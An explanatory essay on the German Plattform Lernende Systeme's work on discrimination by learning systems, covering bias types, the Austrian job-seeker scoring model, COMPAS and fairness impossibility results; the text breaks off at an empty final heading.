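# Plattform Lernende Systeme on discrimination and bias in AI systems

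## The platform and its definition of discrimination

Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems") is a German network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence from research, business and civil society. The federal research ministry founded it in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, where the network is based. The platform uses "learning system" to mean software that derives its rules from data by machine learning. Such software now helps companies sort job applications and helps American judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Members of the platform have tried to define when its decisions discriminate, mainly in a white paper published in June 2019.

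The members are unpaid and work in seven groups, on subjects from robotics to health care. A steering committee appointed by the ministry sets the direction. Dorothee Bär, the federal research minister, and Claudia Eckert, the president of acatech, lead the platform together. Its progress report for 2024 and 2025, *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, describes it as an independent broker between disciplines, though having a minister as co-chair weakens that claim. The report also lists helping Germany become a leading supplier of trustworthy AI among the platform's purposes. This aim and the minister's role are relevant to judging its members' recommendations on how far the state should regulate.

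Much of the platform's recent work concerns the economy. In June 2026, its steering committee discussed the government's AI roadmap, the slow uptake of AI in smaller firms, and cybersecurity (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026). A white paper on AI agents in companies followed in September (idw, *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen*, 2026), and a paper on how large AI models could help different robots work together followed in October (idw, *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität von Robotern*, 2026). Discrimination has remained one of its topics. One of the law and ethics working group's questions for 2024 and 2025 was what political, legal and ethical conditions AI needs to be free of discrimination.

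### Three texts

Susanne Beck of Leibniz University Hannover, Armin Grunwald of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Kai Jacob of the software company SAP and Tobias Matzner of Paderborn University wrote the 2019 white paper *Künstliche Intelligenz und Diskriminierung*. All four belonged to the platform's working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics. The paper covers only systems whose decisions or suggestions affect people's access to services, goods or participation in social life. It gives the four writers' view. The platform as a whole never voted to adopt it, so acatech's notice of the white paper attributes its demands to "members" of the platform.

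The same working group published a more practical guide, *Ethik-Briefing* (Ethics Briefing), on 1 October 2020, according to acatech's entry for the *Ethics Briefing*. *Ethik-Briefing*, by Jessica Heesen and colleagues (2020), is for companies that develop AI, those that build it into products, and the firms and public bodies that use it. Its advice is arranged under three values (self-determination, justice and privacy), and non-discrimination is one of the principles under justice. Grunwald also contributed to the guide, according to the *Ethics guide on artificial intelligence* from his institute, ITAS.

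The third text, *3 Questions for Regina Ammicht Quinn*, is much shorter. In this interview for International Women's Day, Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen and a member of the steering committee, speaks for herself and explains why AI development needs more women and what else might reduce discrimination. Her university announced the interview in *Why does AI research and development need more women?* on 12 March 2019, about three months before the white paper appeared.

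### Like cases and unlike cases

In supervised machine learning, the developer decides beforehand what the program should predict. A developer might give it the records of many past loans, each marked with whether the borrower repaid, and the program finds a rule that fits those records and applies it to new applicants. In unsupervised learning, the developer sets no such target, and the program looks for clusters in the data, as when a retailer wants to divide its customers into types. In both forms, the program sorts people into groups by patterns in their data. Beck and colleagues point out that this practice is older than machine learning, and that statistical features already help determine who gets a loan and who leaves prison on parole. Learning systems use more data and optimise their own calculations.

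Beck and colleagues define discrimination as unjustified unequal treatment of what is alike, or unjustified equal treatment of what is unlike. They note that the Latin *discriminare* means only to distinguish, but they reserve the word discrimination for unjustified cases. Otherwise any sorting of people would be discriminatory, and so would most of social life. The English summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination*, gives a shorter definition: "discrimination exists where there is no justification for equal or unequal treatment".

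The platform's hiring example, taken from Amazon, illustrates unequal treatment of like cases. A large company trained a program on the applications of the people it had hired over ten years, most of them men, and the program then rated women's applications systematically lower. A man and a woman with the same qualifications are alike in everything that matters for the job, yet the program rates the woman lower.

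The definition by Beck and colleagues also covers equal treatment of unlike cases, which is a less familiar idea. They mention special social benefits, which exist because some groups have needs that others do not. Suppose a welfare office used a program that calculated every claim by one formula and ignored disability. A claimant who has to pay for a wheelchair would have good grounds for complaint, even though the program treated all claimants identically. This half of the definition matters for software in particular, because it makes "the same rule for everyone" an incomplete defence of an automated procedure, though it is the obvious one.

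Beck and colleagues also describe discrimination as a continuum with many gradations, rather than as something simply present or absent. Their reason, so far as they give one, is that discrimination depends on whether a treatment is justified, and people can disagree about that in each case. Schools give pupils different grades, employers ask for qualifications, and the tax office puts people into tax classes; a society could hardly do without such distinctions. A quota for women on supervisory boards, the bodies that oversee the management of German companies, is a harder example because it distinguishes by sex, just as the hiring program did. They count it among the generally accepted forms of unequal treatment because its purpose is to counteract a disadvantage. Whether a distinction is discriminatory therefore depends on its purpose as well as the trait it uses.

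Beck and colleagues do not, however, say what varies along the continuum. It could be the size of the harm, the weakness of the reasons or the amount of disagreement. These do not always increase together, since a trivial disadvantage may have no justification while a grave one may have a fairly good one. In any case, a court that hears a complaint must decide whether or not there was discrimination.

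### Three attitudes to statistical judgement

Someone who accepts distinctions in general may still object to a machine that bases them on statistics. Beck and colleagues describe three positions on this.

One response is to reject statistical judgement altogether. Every judgement by a learning system rests on statistical values and categories, so a person could demand to be treated as an individual case, never as a member of a statistically significant group, and regard any other kind of judgement as unjustified. This position is clear, but it would also make the credit scores and parole forecasts used before machine learning unjustified, even where they are accurate and harm nobody in particular.

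Another approach is to accept statistical judgement in principle and examine whether each distinction is appropriate. Beck and colleagues write that software for predicting reoffending is "undoubtedly" discriminatory, because white skin makes a defendant more likely to be rated low risk. They can be this certain because a consensus about skin colour already exists, and they expect such consensus to help with many other distinctions. It will not help with correlations that nobody has thought about before. Each of these needs a new discussion, and a learning system can produce a great many of them.

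A person might also accept the statistical decision if someone gives reasons for it, either an explanation that an outsider can follow or one that refers to the individual case. Heesen and colleagues ask for something similar in the Ethics Briefing. They want everyone involved to be able to follow which data a system processes and why it reaches a result. They think publishing the source code would not be enough, because someone has to translate the technical findings into terms from the affected person's own life.

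Reasons make a decision easier to contest, but a clear reason can still be a bad one. For example, "Many people in your street have defaulted on their loans" reveals only where the applicant lives. A reason based on her own case is harder to give because, as Beck and colleagues stress, machine learning records correlations, not causes. They suggest that people might accept certain forms of discrimination by AI if the decisions were traceable. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, under which discrimination is always unjustified. Here they seem to have returned to the neutral sense of the word.

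They do not choose among the three positions. They later propose removing certain traits from the data and making decisions explainable, which fits the second and third positions but makes little sense for someone who rejects all statistical judgement.

### Groups that exist only in data

Whether a distinction is discriminatory also depends on which groups can suffer discrimination, and the white paper has two tests for this. Under the social context test, a group qualifies only if its members share a trait that society already recognises as a ground of discrimination, such as skin colour, gender, origin, religion, sexual orientation or disability. Article 3 of the German constitution contains a similar list. Under the data structure test, a group also qualifies if its members share only a pattern in mixed data on their card payments, movements, travel and social media activity, provided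 that a learning system puts them at a systematic and unjustified disadvantage.

The example comes from Matzner's earlier work on surveillance. A person who finds somebody suspicious is usually reacting to odd movements or unexpected behaviour, and others can judge whether the suspicion is reasonable. Software may instead pick out suspects from their card transactions, online purchases and phone location data. These "data suspects" form a new group whose members may share no trait that anyone would notice on the street. Beck and colleagues distinguish this from the better-known problem in which a permitted input, such as place of residence, stands in for ethnicity. In that case, the data still correspond to a familiar group. Because data suspects do not form such a group, people have no intuition about whether the suspicion is fair.

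Beck and colleagues are unsure how to treat data suspects, the new groups that automated judgements create. They leave it to research to establish when these groups' disadvantages stop being errors or isolated cases and become a new form of discrimination. The list of recognised traits is workable because people broadly know what is on it, but it doesn't protect data suspects. The test of data structure does protect them, but it lets any group qualify, even people who shop at night and travel on Tuesdays, so only the word "unjustified" separates a grievance from an ordinary classification. Beck and colleagues also see a conflict with developers' efforts to make automated judgements as specific and personal as they can, because more specific judgements create more new groups.

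### The insurance argument

They connect that conflict to solidarity. In Germany's statutory pension and unemployment insurance, each member carries some responsibility for the others. Insurance in general has a similar effect, since people who turn out not to need protection pay for those who do. Beck and colleagues ask what would happen if an algorithm could predict perfectly who will need protection.

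The more accurately an insurer prices each person's risk, the smaller the cross-subsidy between customers. Suppose one of 100 people will lose €10,000 this year, and ignore the insurer's costs. If nobody knows who it will be, each can pay €100 and the pool covers the loss. If a program narrows the risk down to ten people, each with a one in ten chance of the loss, the premium that matches the risk is €1,000 for each of them and nothing for the other 90. If a perfect program identifies the one person, their matching premium is €10,000. That equals the loss, so they can no longer insure against it.

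The perfect predictor is a fiction, as the paper notes, but the middle step of the calculation needs only a fairly good one. The damage a predictor does depends on the insurance scheme. Compulsory public insurance can survive any predictor as long as the law keeps contributions independent of individual risk. A private insurer is more vulnerable, because a competitor with a better predictor can offer the 90 safe customers a lower price and leave the insurer with the rest.

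This argument is probably the most original part of the white paper. It raises an unexpected problem for people who reject statistical judgement because they want to be treated as individuals and never as members of a group, since a perfect predictor would treat them exactly that way. Beck and colleagues conclude that the demand for equal treatment may sometimes have to limit personalisation, and they want a public debate on whether some areas, such as access to certain state benefits, should be closed to judgements by probability. If they are right, a society can have good reason to forbid a distinction even when it is accurate for every person.

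### Whether the definition can settle a case

The white paper opens with seven cases, and the authors remark that in each it is debatable whether the discrimination is really unjustified. In one case, individual pricing, a travel site estimates how much a customer is willing to pay from her place of residence, device and browsing history, and charges her more than another customer for the same hotel room. (The authors add that data protection law limits this practice in Germany.) If the two customers are alike because they want the same room, this is unequal treatment of like cases. If they are unlike because one has more money, the price difference resembles a tax class, a distinction the authors accept. The definition is compatible with either reading, so applying it requires first deciding which similarity matters.

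The definition, as worded, can also support arguments both for and against the quota for women. An opponent can call the quota unequal treatment of equally qualified candidates. A supporter can answer that men and women do not start from the same position, so a board election without a quota treats unlike cases alike.

The definition mostly shifts the dispute to what "unjustified" and "like" mean. It does rule out both the view that every distinction by a machine is wrong and the view that a machine which applies one rule to everybody must be fair. Where people already agree, as they do about skin colour in criminal justice, the definition settles the question quickly, but it does not settle the cases of data suspects or individual prices. Beck and colleagues write that settling every case in advance would be impossible, and that in a democracy the task belongs to society and not to individual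 experts.

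## How data, design and use lead to discrimination

Beck and colleagues think programmers' intentions and mistakes explain only part of the discrimination by software. A learning system can discriminate while doing exactly what its owner wants, and it can absorb distortions from data that its developers chose without prejudiced intent. Beck and colleagues call such distortions biases and sort them into three types, taken from a 1996 paper by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. A pre-existing bias comes from society and enters the software through its data or its makers' attitudes. A technical bias comes from the design, for example from a sensor or a data format. An emergent bias appears only when people use the software.

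Individual pricing treats customers differently without any of the three causes, because the software is meant to charge some customers more. Even someone who thinks it fair to charge more to customers who are willing to pay more should object when the estimate of that willingness is wrong. Suppose two customers are equally willing to pay for a hotel room, but one is charged more because of richer neighbours. They are alike by the seller's own criterion, so the only reason to treat them differently is the seller's profit. Under the white paper's definition, individual pricing therefore seems to discriminate at least against customers whose willingness to pay is wrongly estimated. Whether it discriminates against the others depends on whether profit is a good enough reason for the different prices.

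### Pre-existing bias in hiring data

The hiring program based on Amazon's is a standard example of pre-existing bias. Most of the people hired in the previous ten years were men, so the program treated being male as an advantage. In the white paper's version of the case, the company used the program's ratings to pre-sort applications, which put women at a disadvantage before a recruiter had read any of them.

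But a mostly male workforce does not fully explain this result. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires one in ten of each, or 90 men and 10 women. A program that compares the hired applicants with the rejected ones would find no advantage in being male, but one that is given only the 100 successful applications could easily score men higher because 90 of them came from men. Beck and colleagues mention only successful applications as the input, so the developers' choice of data may have contributed to the result along with any past prejudice.

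### The Austrian job-centre forecast

In her Plattform Lernende Systeme interview, Ammicht Quinn discusses a system that the Austrian employment service, the AMS, had developed to forecast each job seeker's chances of finding work. Women are at a disadvantage in the labour market, so a forecast based on past employment gives them poorer prospects. Ammicht Quinn feared that women would then get less help, and that a low score could also harm their self-image.

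Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the system from official documents in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. The system adds up points for sex, age, citizenship, education, health, work history and a few other characteristics, and a logistic formula turns the total into a probability. People with at least a 66% chance of working for three of the next seven months go into the top group. People with a 25% chance or less of working for six months within two years go into the bottom group. The agency wanted to spend most on the middle group because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the other two.

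The main published model deducted 0.14 points for being female. It also counted care duties for women only, which the agency's head defended by saying that they hardly affected men's prospects. On the usual logistic scale, a deduction of 0.14 multiplies a person's odds by about 0.87. A man with a 67% chance would be in the top group, while an otherwise identical woman would have a 64% chance and fall into the middle group, where she would get more support. Near the lower threshold, the same deduction would turn 27% into 24% and cost her support. (The agency used a separate model for the lower threshold, so the second calculation is only an illustration.)

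Kolleck and Orwat (2020) think nobody can tell from the formula alone whether this scoring discriminates against women or favours them, because that depends on what the agency does with the groups. They discuss the case in *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen*, a background paper from the German parliament's technology assessment office.

The agency defended the model by saying that it captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Beck and colleagues reply to arguments of this kind that justice concerns how things ought to be, while a system that finds patterns in existing data can only reproduce how things are. Allhutter and colleagues add that the forecast could help to make itself true, because people in the bottom group get less support, more of them stay unemployed, and their records go into the next version of the model. It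 is unclear how strong this effect would have been. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the bottom group kept access to 90–95% of support measures and lost only expensive specialised training.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, later tested the version for young adults on the records of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna, keeping 30% for the evaluation. Being female added 0.20 points, while care duties subtracted 1.05. The model put about a third of the people in the wrong group. This is a poor result, because about two thirds of the sample did not find work within the agency's time limit, so predicting that nobody would find work in time would have been about as accurate.

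The model's errors also differed between women and men. Young women in the evaluation found work more often than young men, by 9 percentage points, but the model's predictions widened this gap to 19 points. Among people who did not find work, the model was also 19 points more likely to wrongly rate women's prospects as good than men's. These women risked losing support because the model overrated them, the reverse of what Ammicht Quinn feared.

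This finding calls for caution. Achterhold and colleagues had to rebuild the model from published weights, and only about 20 of the roughly 200 people in the evaluation were in the top group. The agency had also said that everyone under 25 would keep full support whatever their group, so the practical harm at this age might have been small. Even so, it is hard to describe a system simply as biased against women when one version marks them down and another overrates them.

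The forecast is no longer in use. Austria's data protection authority banned it in August 2020, a few months before the planned nationwide start. After several rounds of litigation, the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 1 September 2025. It reasoned that human advisers interviewed each job seeker, could override the score and made the real decision. The authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). But the employment agency had to delete the system's data in 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out reviving the system, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The case concerned data protection law, so the ruling does not settle whether the scores discriminated against women.

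### Technical bias

Technical bias can occur without machine learning. In the white paper's example, a manufacturer chose and adjusted the sensors of an automatic soap dispenser using one white test person. The dispenser went into production and did not respond when a person with darker skin held out a hand. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced, and a second test person might have been enough to prevent it.

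A soap dispenser that fails to dispense soap does little harm, but similar failures in other systems can be serious. Kolleck and Orwat cite comparisons of commercial face recognition systems used in the United States. The systems misidentified women and people with dark skin most often. When the police use such a system, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

For Beck and colleagues, technical bias also includes the loss of meaning when developers translate human concepts into mathematical ones. The Austrian model is a good example, although they do not discuss it. It had three levels of education, and the highest covered both secondary school and university. It therefore treated unlike cases equally, giving a school leaver and a doctor the same value. The agency expected its advisers to consider detailed qualifications themselves, so whether the crude scale did any harm depended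 on how carefully they did so.

Even screen size can affect which businesses people see. People click on the first page of search results more than on later pages, and a small screen fits fewer results on that page. A business that appears on the first page on one device may therefore appear on a later page on another.

### Emergent bias

Some software causes no trouble until people misread its output, move it to a setting it was not built for, or keep using it after society has changed. As an example of misreading, Kolleck and Orwat describe a program that predicted deaths among pneumonia patients and gave those with asthma a lower risk than others. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, so more of them had survived. The prediction accurately described past patients under the treatment they had received, but a doctor who used it to decide who could go home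 would have sent away some of the patients in most danger.

The Austrian forecast had a similar weakness. As Achterhold and colleagues point out, it predicted people's chances assuming that advisers would keep giving support as before. But the agency wanted to use it to decide who needed support, which requires knowing people's chances without support. Someone whose prospects were good only because people like her usually got a training course could have ended up in the group that got fewer courses.

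Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the white paper's main example of harm that arises in use. Tay learned from its conversations, and a coordinated group of users fed it hateful messages until it made racist, sexist and antisemitic remarks. The programmers had not intended this, and the messages that caused it did not exist before the release. Tay is an odd case for a paper mainly about access to goods and services, since it did not allocate anything. Its remarks could certainly hurt people, but a definition of discrimination based on treating like cases alike does little to explain what was wrong with them.

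The search advertising case is harder to classify. On an American search site, first names associated with Black Americans, such as DeShawn and Jermaine, brought up advertisements linking the person to an arrest warrant or a crime more often than names such as Emma did. The advertisements appeared whether or not there had ever been a warrant. Beck and colleagues do not explain where the pattern came from. Advertisers might have written different texts for different names, which would be a pre-existing bias, or the system might have learned from users' clicks, which would be an emergent one. Either way, the bias can harm someone other than the person searching, such as a job applicant whose name an employer looks up.

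### The predictive policing loop

Police forces can use software to suggest where officers should patrol. Beck and colleagues warn that officers record more offences in an area simply because they are there, so the software suggests even more patrols there. They list prejudiced police records as a pre-existing bias, but the loop arises when the software is used. A simple numerical example shows when the loop preserves an error and when it makes the error worse.

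Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police have 100 patrols and send 60 to North and 40 to South, perhaps because of an old prejudice. If each patrol records one offence a week, the police record 60 offences in North and 40 in South. Software that divides patrols in proportion to recorded offences will then repeat the 60/40 split every week. The false difference stays the same size, and each week's figures seem to confirm it.

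If the software moves five patrols each week to the district with more recorded offences, the split becomes 65 to 35, then 70 to 30, and after eight weeks all 100 patrols are in North. South then has no recorded crime, although its actual crime rate has not changed. People in North face more police checks than the crime there warrants, and people in South lose protection.

The loop is weaker if the police also have information that does not depend on patrols. Suppose residents of each district report 50 offences a week themselves. The first week's totals are then 110 and 90, and the proportional rule sends 55 patrols to North and 45 to South. The week after, it sends 52.5 and 47.5 on average, and the gap keeps halving. The rule that moves five patrols a week would still send them all to North, because it depends only on which district has the higher total, however small the difference. Real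 policing is more complicated, since patrols may deter crime and residents may not report it equally often. But the example suggests that the strength of the loop depends on both the source of the data and the rule for acting on it.

### What developers can find before release

Beck and colleagues distinguish discriminatory input, such as biased data and design decisions, from discrimination that shows only in the output, during test runs or actual use. Developers can in principle find and correct discriminatory input by examining the data and code, though the amount of both often makes this difficult. An inspector could have noticed that most of the people in the hiring data were men, but might have seen nothing wrong with a rule that sends patrols where the police record most crime.

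In the Austrian case, Kolleck and Orwat think the public would probably never have learned how the system treated women with care duties if the agency had not published its formula. But inspecting the formula could not show how often the model would be wrong about women and men. Achterhold and colleagues needed people's later employment records to find that out.

Tests before release can also miss problems. Amsterdam found biased results when it tested a program for detecting welfare fraud, and revised the program. Some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city abandoned the project, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025).

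Beck and colleagues argue that checks before release are especially weak for learning systems because some of these systems go on learning while in use, so the version that developers approved is soon out of date. Such a system might draw a general rule from one atypical case and apply it to everyone who comes later. Developers can limit this kind of learning but cannot rule it out completely.

The other reason is the data. Training needs so much of it that developers mostly take it from the internet instead of using their own filtered collections. Internet data reflects existing discrimination and may exaggerate it, because only some of a society's views appear online, possibly the more extreme ones.

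### Language models and the three types

The point about internet data matters more now than in 2019, because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. In a later brochure on generative AI, which produces text and images, Plattform Lernende Systeme names social justice among the values that rules for this technology should protect.

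Pre-existing bias is still a useful category for these models because prejudices in their training text can carry over into their answers. Technical bias also still applies, for example when a company asks a model to reduce an applicant's career to a score from one to ten. The Tay case fits less well because many current chatbots do not retrain themselves on every conversation, so hostile users cannot permanently change them in the same way.

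General-purpose language models are normally used in settings they were not built for. Beck and colleagues treat such use as a special risk, so this part of their account needs more revision. A company can, for example, ask such a model to rank job applications although nobody built it for hiring. An inspector may then have no ten-year file of past hires to examine, only a vast collection of text that has little to do with the job.

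This makes testing the output more important. A company can, for example, give the model the same application many times, changing only the first name from a man's to a woman's, and compare the ratings. A consistent gap between the ratings would be unequal treatment of like cases.

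## Selecting criteria, fairness goals and diverse teams

Changing the first name on an application can reveal unequal treatment by a finished program. The platform's texts also contain proposals for how developers should prevent such treatment while building the program: deleting protected traits from the data, making fairness a training goal, and recruiting more diverse teams.

### Deleting protected traits

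Beck and colleagues want developers to remove from the input any trait that society regards as discriminatory in the given context, such as ethnicity. They concede that this leaves the problem of proxy variables, which are permitted inputs from which a program can infer the missing trait. Their example is COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Race was not among its inputs, but they argue that it discriminated by race through inputs such as address and financial situation.

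The best-known evidence comes from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. Its reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 44.85% of Black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants had scored above 4. Among those arrested again, 27.99% of Black defendants and 47.72% of white defendants had scored 4 or lower.

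The developer, equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had ignored the different base rates of reoffending, and that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. The reporters' own figures give this some support. Among defendants who scored above 4, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Both figures are probably too high, because the reporters made a mistake in assembling their data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the racial gap in errors remains.

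Leaving race out was not enough to make the errors equal. Proxies may have caused the gap, but different base rates can produce a similar one.

Sometimes a score has to take a protected trait, such as sex, into account to be fairer. ProPublica also found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. A judge who interprets the rating the same way for women and men treats different cases alike, which can also be discrimination under the white paper's definition. The developer offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

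Developers may also need the trait to find out whether their program discriminates. The reporters could compare error rates by race only because the sheriff's office had recorded each defendant's race. An employer that never asks about ethnicity cannot make the same comparison for its applicants. One solution is to keep the trait in a separate file that testers can use but the program never receives. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, permits, under strict conditions, holding such sensitive data to detect bias.

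### When removing a proxy works

According to Beck and colleagues, it is disputed whether developers can successfully clean data in advance. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017), which they cite, gives a more precise answer by examining how a protected trait influences a decision and which of these routes of influence people are willing to accept.

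The paper's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied more often to the most competitive departments, and once researchers took this into account, women's chances were slightly better than men's. People who accept the choice of department as a legitimate reason for the overall gap will see no discrimination in it, while people who think the university steered women towards those departments will disagree, even though the admission figures are the same.

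Kilbertus and colleagues show that removing a proxy from the inputs is enough if the proxy does not influence any other input. Otherwise, its effect can remain. Suppose people in a heavily patrolled district have two more police stops on record than other people, only because of where they live, and a program adds three risk points for each stop. If the developers remove the district from the inputs, its residents still get six extra points. The developers can eliminate this effect by keeping the district as an input and having the program subtract six points for living there.

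It is hard to know whether the district caused the extra stops. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that such questions cannot in general be answered from statistics about the inputs, predictions and outcomes, because different causal relationships can produce identical data. Developers therefore have to justify an assumption about causes that machine learning cannot supply.

More thorough cleaning also has a limit. A developer might alter the data until nobody could infer a person's group from it, both among people in general and among people with the same outcome. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ between groups, data that meets both conditions is useless for predicting the outcome.

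### Representative data

In the Ethics Briefing, Heesen and colleagues say developers can either filter out discriminatory variables and publish a record of how they did it, or use data that adequately represents the relevant groups. These are odd alternatives because they solve different problems. More varied test data would have helped with the soap dispenser that failed to detect darker skin. But a perfectly representative sample of the Austrian labour market would still contain women's disadvantages, and a forecasting model would learn them. Developers also can't check whether a sample represents ethnic groups properly without knowing who belongs to which group, which is information the first option removes.

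There is good experimental evidence that better samples reduce bias. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked roughly 400 machine learning engineers to write a program that predicted people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. They randomly gave some engineers data with realistic gaps in who had been sampled, and others data without those gaps. Engineers with better data wrote less biased programs, and the researchers concluded that biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit arose because engineers with better data worked harder.

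Rebalancing a flawed data set is less reliable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The result looked fair on the usual measures when checked on the rebalanced data, but a comparison with data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send out matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

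### Fairness as a training goal

Beck and colleagues also suggest making fair treatment itself the goal of machine learning, instead of the most efficient or accurate classification. Heesen and colleagues ask for slightly less, namely fairness in addition to efficiency. In both versions, someone has to express fairness in numbers. Beck and colleagues doubt that a formula can capture everything people mean by justice, and they support this with three conditions from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*:

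- **Calibration:** of the people in a group given a risk score of 10%, 10% turn out to have the predicted trait, and the same holds for every other score and in every group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the trait receive the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the trait receive the same average score in each group.

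Kleinberg and colleagues connect the COMPAS dispute to these conditions. ProPublica's criticism concerned the two kinds of balance, while the program's defenders pointed to calibration. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

The proof is short. Let p be the base rate in a group, x the average score of its members who have the trait, and y the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, because at every score the share of people with the trait matches the score. The same average is also a weighted mix of x and y, so

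p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If x is less than 1, the equation gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If x is 1, then y must be 0, and the program is certain and correct about everyone.

A small example shows how large the conflict can be. Groups A and B each have 100 defendants, with reoffending rates of 50% and 20%, and a calibrated program gives everyone a score of either 0.6 or 0.1. In group A, 80 people score 0.6, of whom 48 reoffend, and 20 score 0.1, of whom 2 reoffend. In group B, 20 people score 0.6, of whom 12 reoffend, and 80 score 0.1, of whom 8 reoffend.

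| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Average score of people who reoffend | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Average score of people who do not | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| False-positive rate at a cut-off of 0.5 | 64% | 10% |
| False-negative rate at a cut-off of 0.5 | 4% | 40% |

A score of 0.6 means the same in both groups, but with this cut-off, a person who will not reoffend is more than six times as likely to be wrongly classified as likely to reoffend in group A as in the other group.

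The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Suppose COMPAS's overall figures had held for both groups, so that 61% of people with higher scores reoffended and COMPAS missed 37% of future reoffenders. The false-positive rates would still have been 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Different base rates could therefore explain much of the gap the reporters found.

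This does not show that the program is fair, because the base rates are calculated from arrests rather than crimes, so a calibrated score reproduces any distortion caused by uneven policing.

### An error in the white paper

Beck and colleagues explain the two balance conditions the wrong way round. They write that balance for the positive class prevents a group from having too many false positives, and that balance for the negative class does the same for false negatives. But the positive class consists of people who really have the trait, so a program's only possible mistake about them is a false negative. Beck and colleagues' English summary contains the same error.

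Swapping the terms does not affect the theorem, but it could mislead a developer. Someone who followed the white paper's explanation to protect harmless defendants from false suspicion would equalise the scores of those who reoffend. "Ensures" is also too strong, even with the terms the right way round. Suppose all the harmless people in one group score 0.3, while in another group half of them score 0 and half score 0.6. Both groups average 0.3, but at a cut-off of 0.5 their false-positive rates are 0% and 50%.

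### What the theorem leaves open

Beck and colleagues see the result as an inherent technical limit on building fairness into machine learning. This is partly misleading because the result, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, applies equally to human decision-makers, such as a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

People can still choose among the theorem's conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues mention work by Moritz Hardt and others, who do not require calibration and can therefore equalise both kinds of error. The same prediction may then mean a different risk in each group, which gives a judge a reason to treat the groups differently. The choice should depend on what the score is for. In court, a false positive can keep a harmless defendant in jail, so equal false-positive rates matter a great deal. When a school uses a program to offer extra tutoring, the more serious mistake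 is to overlook a pupil who needs it.

Another option is to accept approximate fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that as the permitted differences between groups shrink towards zero, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the program must predict almost perfectly. But people may accept larger differences. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed differences of up to five percentage points in false positives, false negatives and the share of positive predictions that are correct. They found many possible combinations within these limits when the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

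COMPAS falls within that range. With ProPublica's base rates, a program could keep all three differences between Black and white defendants within five percentage points. For example, it could have false-positive rates of 26% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants, miss 55% and 50% of future reoffenders, and be correct in 65% and 60% of its positive predictions. But it would then miss about half of all future reoffenders, while COMPAS missed 37%.

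Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real data sets. They found fair selections of every size they tried among Taiwanese borrowers, where the default rates of men and women differed by about 3 points. They found none for a German exam in Ukraine, where the results of rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points. Their method used the actual outcomes to pick people, so it shows that fair selections can exist but doesn't show that a developer could find them beforehand.

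More accurate prediction also reduces the conflict. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows that for a score that is calibrated across the whole population, the weighted sum of miscalibration and imbalance between two groups equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread across the outcomes. In the example with groups A and B, this total is 0.165 × 0.33, or about 0.054. Halving the squared error would halve the total, whereas a fairness adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only shift unfairness between miscalibration and imbalance. However, unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total does not prove that a program is fair.

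Base rates may also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes how equal error rates and equally reliable positive predictions can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to the rule.

A perfect predictor would meet all three of Kleinberg's fairness conditions. By Beck and colleagues' insurance argument, it would also leave the people who most need protection unable to buy insurance. A program could therefore satisfy every condition and still undermine solidarity, which supports Beck and colleagues' doubt about formulas better than Kleinberg's theorem does.

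### Norms that are not in the data

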